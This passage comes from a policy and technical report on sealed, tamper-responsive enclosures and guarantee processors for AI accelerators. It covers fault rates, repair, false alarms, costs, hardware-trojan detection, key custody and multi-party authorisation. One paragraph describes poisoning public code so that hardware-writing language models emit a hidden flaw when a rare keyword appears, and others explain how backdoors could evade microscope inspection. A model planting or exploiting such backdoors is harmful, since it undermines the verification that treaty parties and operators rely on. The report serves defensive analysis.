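| 72 | 86 kW | 128 GB/s | 10 |

Meta's breakdown lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs, but the percentage it gives corresponds to 126. Using the lower number would reduce the fault rate by about 7%.

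Newer data from Meta give a wider range. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 78% again related to hardware. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 0.08 hardware faults per accelerator per year, or six for a rack of 72. But the paper also gives an expected rate of one failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. If 78% of those were hardware faults, there would be 0.23 per accelerator per year, or about 16 for the rack.

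Many of these faults would not require anyone to open the enclosure. In the newer Meta job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and data corruption to seven machines, so counting interruptions overstates the number of repairs. A firmware bug caused a growing number of storage failures. Rebooting usually cleared faults in the operating system's kernel.

Planned maintenance often needs no physical access. *TrainMover* (2024) lists bug fixes, urgent security patches and updates to firmware and drivers among the frequent reasons for interrupting training. An operator can deliver all of these over the network if the guarantee processor accepts them.

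Engineers can also find many faults remotely. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. The tool collects data from every GPU, so an enclosure would have to let that data out.

The Llama 3 team needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days. This is encouraging, but it measures the work of keeping the training job running, and software can move a job off a dead GPU without anyone repairing it. Neither Meta paper reports how many parts technicians replaced, the number a designer of sealed enclosures most needs. Petrie and Aarne list how often maintenance is needed, and how far that could fall, among the questions that need more investigation.

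### Spare capacity

Operators already keep spare machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run that used 60 servers (480 GPUs) and kept four more as spares. The team had hardware problems almost every week, but could repair or replace a failed server. In an enclosure that stays shut, the spares have to be inside from the start and last as long as everything else.

The number of spares a sealed rack needs depends on how many faults are permanent. At 0.14 faults per accelerator per year, a rack of 72 would lose about 30 accelerators in four years if every fault permanently disabled one. It would lose about nine if one fault in four did so, and about two if one in twenty did. Two spares would add about 3% to the number of accelerators, and nine would add 12.5%. Cautious operators would want a few more spares than the average loss, since some racks will have more permanent faults than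 average.

The network also has to keep working when accelerators fail. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be simpler in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in the grids that join Google's TPUs, where data may have to route around the failed chip. Training software is also getting better at handling these failures. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into groups of thousands of GPUs and let the healthy groups continue while one recovers. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three.

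An enclosure around a single accelerator needs no internal spares, because the operator can swap the whole unit. A supervised workshop could then repair or scrap the failed one. Swapping adds cost only for units that a technician could otherwise have repaired on the spot. However, these enclosures have far more data to encrypt than larger ones.

### Supervised repair

The alternative is to open the enclosure with an inspector present. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be on site a great deal at first, and later to return for random checks or when the operator asks to replace failed hardware. MIRI's eight-rack enclosure has doors so that it can be opened this way.

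Suppose a fleet of 100,000 accelerators sits in racks of 72, and one hardware fault in four needs a technician. That would mean about 3,450 openings a year, or nine or ten a day. If each took two inspectors two hours, the work would occupy about eight people full time. Four spare accelerators in each rack would let the operator wait until four had failed, cutting openings to about 860 a year. The spares would cost more than the inspectors, but opening the enclosures less often would give an attacker fewer opportunities.

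Supervised repair is manageable at a large data centre with resident inspectors. It would be much harder across hundreds of small sites, where an inspector's journey could take longer than the repair. A tamper-responsive enclosure also needs a way to recognise an authorised opening. If one inspector's credentials could switch off the sensors, stealing them might be easier than defeating the tamper-detecting mesh. The design could require credentials from both the inspector and the operator, and erase the keys before the door opened, so that someone had to approve the machine again afterwards.

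### What a false alarm costs

If a false alarm destroys the hardware, the acceptable rate is very low. Suppose the operator uses each rack for four years and accepts losing 1% of its hardware to false alarms over that time. Each rack's enclosure could then raise only one false alarm every 400 years on average. A fleet of 1,389 racks would still lose three or four a year, worth about $14 million at MIRI's assumed price of $4 million per rack.

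Smaller enclosures would not change the average loss if each had the same false-alarm rate. The same 100,000 accelerators in individual enclosures would produce 250 false alarms a year, each destroying one accelerator. But a rack-sized enclosure probably needs more sensors, and losing 72 accelerators at once is more disruptive.

A manufacturer would have trouble proving that it had met the target. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was no higher than one in 400 years, it would need about 1,200 enclosure-years of testing without a false alarm. It could run 1,200 enclosures for a year with electric heaters in place of the accelerators, though this would not reveal problems that appear only as the sensors age.

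The calculation also assumes that false alarms happen independently, but a cooling failure could overheat a hundred racks at once. If the heat triggered their tamper sensors and set off the destructive charges, the operator would lose $400 million of hardware. It would be safer to respond to overheating by erasing the keys and cutting the power, and to keep the destructive charge for signs of physical entry.

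Erasing keys is far cheaper. If restoring them took a day, the operator would lose one of the rack's 1,460 days of use, worth about $2,700. The same 1% budget would then allow nearly four false alarms per rack per year. This is a strong reason to erase only the keys wherever the operator's promise allows it.

### What operators would pay

Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would ordinarily tolerate a cost increase of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required the enclosure and 20% if it had high-level support. For a $4 million rack, those limits are $40,000–80,000, $200,000 and $800,000.

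The materials might be affordable. MIRI estimates that parts for its eight-rack enclosure would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate assumes mass production and excludes guards and inspections. It also covers only a shielded room with sensors for stray signals, and a tamper-responsive enclosure needs more than that.

The running costs could matter more. A rough total for a sealed rack might include 0.5% for materials, 0.5% of its computing power for encryption at the network boundary, 3% for two spare accelerators, 1% for false alarms and 1–2% for warmer chips. That comes to 6–7%, which is more than Petrie and Aarne think regulation alone would justify. With nine spares, it would be about 16%. A rack that inspectors could open would need fewer spares, so whether the enclosure is affordable may depend on supervised repair.

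### Waiting for new chips or retrofitting old ones

Building the protection into accelerators would give designers more control over the cooling and wiring. However, Petrie and Aarne estimate that the protected accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips, counting from when the manufacturer begins serious work. If that work began at the end of 2026, they would displace older chips between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The estimate assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing quickly. If growth slowed, older accelerators would remain a useful share of the total for longer.

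Retrofitting could be faster, especially with a large enclosure. Designing a box to fit around a standard tray or rack requires less knowledge of the chips inside, and the box can use the existing coolant connections. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to three years for a tamper-evident enclosure, and two to four for a full flexHEG that proves easy to integrate. Those estimates would put deployment between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. Only the fastest tamper-evident retrofit could still meet their goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

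The comparison also favours new chips less than it seems to, because "displace" here refers to frontier AI development. H100s too old to help train a leading model can still be used to strip the safeguards from one, which may take only 160 of them. A treaty to protect safeguards would therefore have to require that older accelerators be retrofitted, registered or retired, even after every new one had protection built in.

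## Whether the contents and the disabling mechanism can be trusted

An enclosure protects whatever is sealed inside it, including any backdoor. If someone plants a flaw in a guarantee processor before the factory seals it, inspectors can find every seal intact and still be wrong about what the device does. A state that relies on the device to verify a rival's promise therefore has to worry about everything that happened before sealing. The operator fears that the sealed box contains a way to spy on its work or shut down its data centre.

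### Backdoors that reach a whole production run

A chip begins as code that describes its logic. Design software turns the code into a layout, a foundry prints the layout onto silicon through patterned masks, and other companies package and test the result. Packaging and testing can give up to ten parties access to a chip before delivery, according to *ZTEE*, an essay from the blockchain research group Flashbots.

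The foundry uses the same masks for every chip in a run, so one altered mask file can put the same backdoor in every chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, warn that a single person with access to the files could do this without the rest of the factory noticing. The manufacturer can't remove the change with an update.

A backdoor in the original design is harder to find because the finished chip matches its blueprint. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Cryptographers have established methods for examining a cipher, but the design of physical defences is a less mature science, so a deliberate weakness in an enclosure could look like an ordinary engineering compromise.

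An attacker could also compromise a chip through the tools used to design it. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models that write hardware code. The attacker plants examples in public code that the models learn from, so that a rare keyword in an engineer's request makes the model produce a circuit with a hidden flaw. The circuit can still pass the usual functional checks.

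Packaging adds risks because modern packages often combine several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, from different factories. A malicious chiplet can eavesdrop on its neighbours or impersonate them. Knechtel and colleagues favour moving the security functions into the interposer, the base layer that connects the chiplets, and making it with older technology in a trusted domestic factory. They report that the security monitoring reduces performance by about 4% on average. This could work for a single country, but under a treaty each state would be most suspicious of the other's domestic factory.

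### What imaging can find

A laboratory can check a chip against its layout by stripping away the chip's layers and photographing them with an electron microscope. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how a team led by Endres Puschner and Steffen Becker tested how well this works in 2023. The team had the design files for chips made at four process sizes, from 90 down to 28 nanometres, as well as the chips themselves. They couldn't plant backdoors in finished chips, so a colleague made small changes to the files, and the team looked for mismatches without knowing what or where the changes were.

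The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all of those at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres. The three it missed were at 28 nanometres. Its software also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip's logic.

Dorschel and colleagues have since analysed the same images with better software, which detected all the original changes. But they also found pairs of cells that look identical or nearly identical in the images and do opposite things. For example, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other inverts it. Such pairs existed at all four sizes and were most common at 28 nanometres. By swapping these cells, the researchers designed a backdoor in Ibex, an open-source processor core, that gives an attacker privileges they shouldn't have and that someone inspecting similar images would not see.

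Designers can identify these pairs of cells in advance and avoid using them, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to add little overhead. More expensive imaging might also distinguish the cells in some pairs. However, the researchers considered only an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another, and a fully malicious foundry could make subtler changes to the silicon itself.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable imaging test on a chip with features as small as a current accelerator's. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports an exercise with 7-nanometre technology, in which 23 designers in four teams tried to leave three attackers no room for a backdoor. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. The exercise took place before manufacture, so it shows that backdoors would fit in such a chip but did not test whether a microscope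 would find them.

False alarms also matter more on a large chip. The 2023 rate was about one per 3,000 cells. At that rate, a simple security chip with a million cells would produce roughly 330 false alarms, which an analyst could examine by hand. An H100 would produce 1.3 million if half of its 80 billion transistors were in cells of ten transistors each, and one person spending a minute on each alarm would need more than ten years to check a single accelerator. This is a strong argument for putting the trusted functions on a small, separate chip, although a guarantee processor that also repeats some of the accelerator's calculations would need many more cells than a simple security chip.

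### Choosing the sample

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests testing one in every thousand finished devices extensively, and perhaps using the most expensive imaging on only some of those.

If a backdoor is in the whole production run, every sampled chip contains it, and detection depends only on whether the laboratory recognises it. If an attacker alters just a few devices, perhaps during packaging, the attacker needs the sample to miss them. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 63% if there are 1,000 of them, but only 15% if there are 160, which could be enough devices to strip a model's safeguards.

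Random allocation makes a small batch of altered devices harder to use. If devices go to buyers at random, an operator that buys a tenth of a factory's output would need to get about 1,600 devices altered to receive 160 of them. That would raise the chance that the laboratory's sample includes an altered device to 80%, though the laboratory would still have to spot the alteration.

A positive result could start a dispute, because the examination destroys much of the evidence. Flashbots' *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop, discusses how a laboratory could prove that its photographs came from a particular chip. Without such proof, a laboratory could dishonestly frame a manufacturer or, out of laziness, pass chips it had never examined. The participants suggested examining chips in public and testing the laboratories by secretly including some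 altered chips, but did not arrive at a complete procedure. Under a treaty, each side would probably want its own experts present throughout the examination.

Infrared imaging is a less destructive check because infrared light passes through silicon. It can show which areas of a chip have no transistors, so a large unexplained addition would be noticeable. Flashbots calculates that a backdoor triggered by one particular 64-bit value needs more than 400 transistors, which may be enough to see. But infrared can't show the wiring in the deeper layers, and the camera needs a clear view of the back of the chip, which a tamper-detecting mesh or resin would block. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the chip and then watch someone seal it. Anyone who comes later can check the enclosure but has to rely on those inspectors for what is inside.

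### Who has handled the key

A copied key may leave no physical trace. Manufacturers commonly generate a device's key on another computer and write it into the chip, so whoever runs that computer could keep a copy and use it to forge reports.

Flashbots rejects this method and would have the chip generate its key from its own electrical noise, ideally combined with a physically unclonable function. The private key then never has to leave the chip. Generating the key late also means that the companies that handled the chip earlier had no key to copy.

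The verifier also needs a register of public keys to tell which signatures come from genuine devices. Someone who controls the register could add a key whose private half is on an ordinary computer. It would be safer for the device to generate its key after sealing, while both sides watch, and for each side to record the public half in its own copy of the register. Both sides would have to repeat this procedure after any repair that replaced the chip.

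On arrival at the data centre, an inspector can send the device a random number to sign. A counterfeit without the registered key will fail this test. Passing does not prove that the device is still attached to the right accelerator, or that nobody has altered the sensors around it. Petrie and Aarne note that retrofitting also gives someone a chance to divert accelerators before the guarantee processor is fitted. Putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's own die removes that chance, but inspectors then have to check a much larger chip. Retrofits would need tamper-evident packaging and a count at each stage to cover the period before fitting.

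### A switch in someone else's hands

A mechanism that can stop an accelerator is useful to anyone who learns how to trigger it. At $30,000 each, 100,000 accelerators are worth $3 billion, and a hostile state might be able to ruin them by faking the signs of a break-in. Keeping the trigger off the network makes this harder but doesn't help against a saboteur in the building. With expiring licences, the authoriser can stop the machines without sending a shutdown command, by refusing to renew the licences.

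The guarantee processor would also be a good place to spy from, because in the interlock design everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through it, including a developer's model. Petrie and Aarne therefore list having no hidden surveillance or control as a design requirement, and want third parties to be able to verify that the system works as intended.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful accelerator designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

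NVIDIA denied having one. In a post a few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should have neither kill switches nor backdoors. He said a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw beyond the owner's control and would attract hackers. He distinguished it from a phone's remote-wipe feature, which the owner chooses to use.

Reber's argument is strong against a secret switch, or one that a single outsider can operate. It is weaker against a mechanism that responds only to a break-in, if the operator has examined its design and agreed to it. But an operator with a closed chip cannot tell which kind it has bought, so NVIDIA's denial could not settle the matter.

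### What American legislation would require

The Chip Security Act, the anti-smuggling bill, has become less prescriptive since lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. An early version required location verification before an advanced chip could go abroad, according to the summary in The Lobby's *H.R. 3447*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version does not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, and the commerce secretary can waive parts of it.

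*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, under which a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site count as one. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require such a mechanism. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a smuggler could prepare for each audit.

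Industry has disputed whether tracking is possible, but Bill Foster, who cosponsored the act, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him they could track chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The defence bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. If passed, the act would require exported accelerators to have location tracking or inventory monitoring. A foreign buyer would have reason to wonder what else the tracking software reports, especially as US officials could audit the results,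 although the required tracking would not show what a chip computes.

### Open designs and secret defences

Publishing the design would let both sides look for backdoors, but enclosure makers prefer to keep it secret, and certification can reinforce that preference. Flashbots points out that the higher levels of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating secure products, require developers to keep the design confidential.

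Keeping the design secret offers less protection under a treaty, because an operator can take apart some of its own enclosures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes also publishing how the factories are overseen, because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the procedures anyway. Publishing the design does help smaller attackers, such as thieves, who might otherwise have to buy several enclosures to learn it. A maker could publish the design and keep only device-specific details secret, such as the key or the random layout of a mesh.

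Foundries are the harder obstacle, because they forbid customers to publish a chip's physical layout, which reveals details of the manufacturing process. An inspector needs that layout to compare with a microscope image. Projects such as OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, publish most of the logic but withhold the layout. The most advanced process for which Flashbots found open files was 130 nanometres. A chip made at 130 nanometres can cost 20 times as much as the same chip made at 28, and be 5 to 10 times worse in power or speed. A simple signing chip might tolerate that, but a processor that has to keep up with an accelerator's traffic probably couldn't.

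Flashbots suggests letting a chosen group of verifiers see the confidential files and confirm that the layout matches the published logic. One honest verifier could be enough to expose a mismatch. But if the foundry picks the verifiers, a suspicious state has little reason to believe any of them is honest, so each side would need to appoint its own.

### Building the device together

Rival blocs could design the device together and make each other justify every choice, or each could build its own guarantee processor and require the two to agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a version of the second approach in which the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor then can't approve a forbidden computation or hide a secret in an outgoing message unless the other has a matching flaw. The comparison check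 also needs protection, perhaps from two nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. The total overhead might rise from 5% to 10%.

This arrangement protects against false approvals but makes shutdowns easier. Either bloc could design its processor to produce a mismatch at a chosen moment, which would lock every device. A state that mainly fears sabotage might prefer that a mismatch raise an alarm and leave the accelerator running.

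Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's accelerators. Each would then have a strong reason to make its enclosures hard to open. This arrangement suits a passive, tamper-evident enclosure, but few states would accept destructive charges built by a rival. It does not suit the guarantee processor, because the bloc that designed the processor could hide a flaw in the licence system and use that flaw to restrict the other's chips.

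Joint oversight of the factory would intrude less on the data centre. Each bloc could post a representative at the factory, lock the machines to the approved design and send chips to randomly chosen testing sites. The flexHEG report argues that even an imperfect version would probably make production harder to attack than the finished device. That is plausible for a small production line making guarantee processors, but nobody has tried such oversight, and a foundry that makes chips for many customers may not admit foreign inspectors.

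### Who holds the authorisation keys

Whoever can sign a device's updates and licences controls it, even if the device is perfectly made. If one government holds the signing keys, it can stop a rival's accelerators during a crisis, or threaten to. It can also exempt its own machines by signing any licences it likes. If a company holds the keys, the government where it is based may be able to compel it to do the same, and the company gains leverage over customers who compete with it. States that import their accelerators would be most exposed, which gives them a reason to build their own.

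Petrie and Aarne would have the device accept an update only when enough named parties have approved it. In a k-of-n scheme, n parties hold keys and any k of them can authorise a change. Forcing through a malicious update takes k keys, while blocking a good one takes n − k + 1 refusals. With five parties, the choice looks like this:

| Approvals required | Keys needed to force an update | Refusals needed to block one |
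|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The protection a signature threshold gives depends on how independent the parties are. If three of the five are companies in one country, a three-signature rule may leave that country's government in control. If four signatures were required, the government would need at least one from outside the country, but the two outside parties could together block any repair of a security flaw.

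Licence renewals make the threshold harder to choose, because the accelerators stop if renewal is refused. Petrie and Aarne allow different thresholds for different decisions, so the parties could require four signatures for new rules and fewer for renewals. If one signature were enough to renew, no rival could shut down a state's accelerators by refusing to sign, but the state could keep renewing its own licences after breaking the agreement. With a threshold high enough to prevent that, the other parties could shut down a state that had kept the agreement if enough of them colluded.
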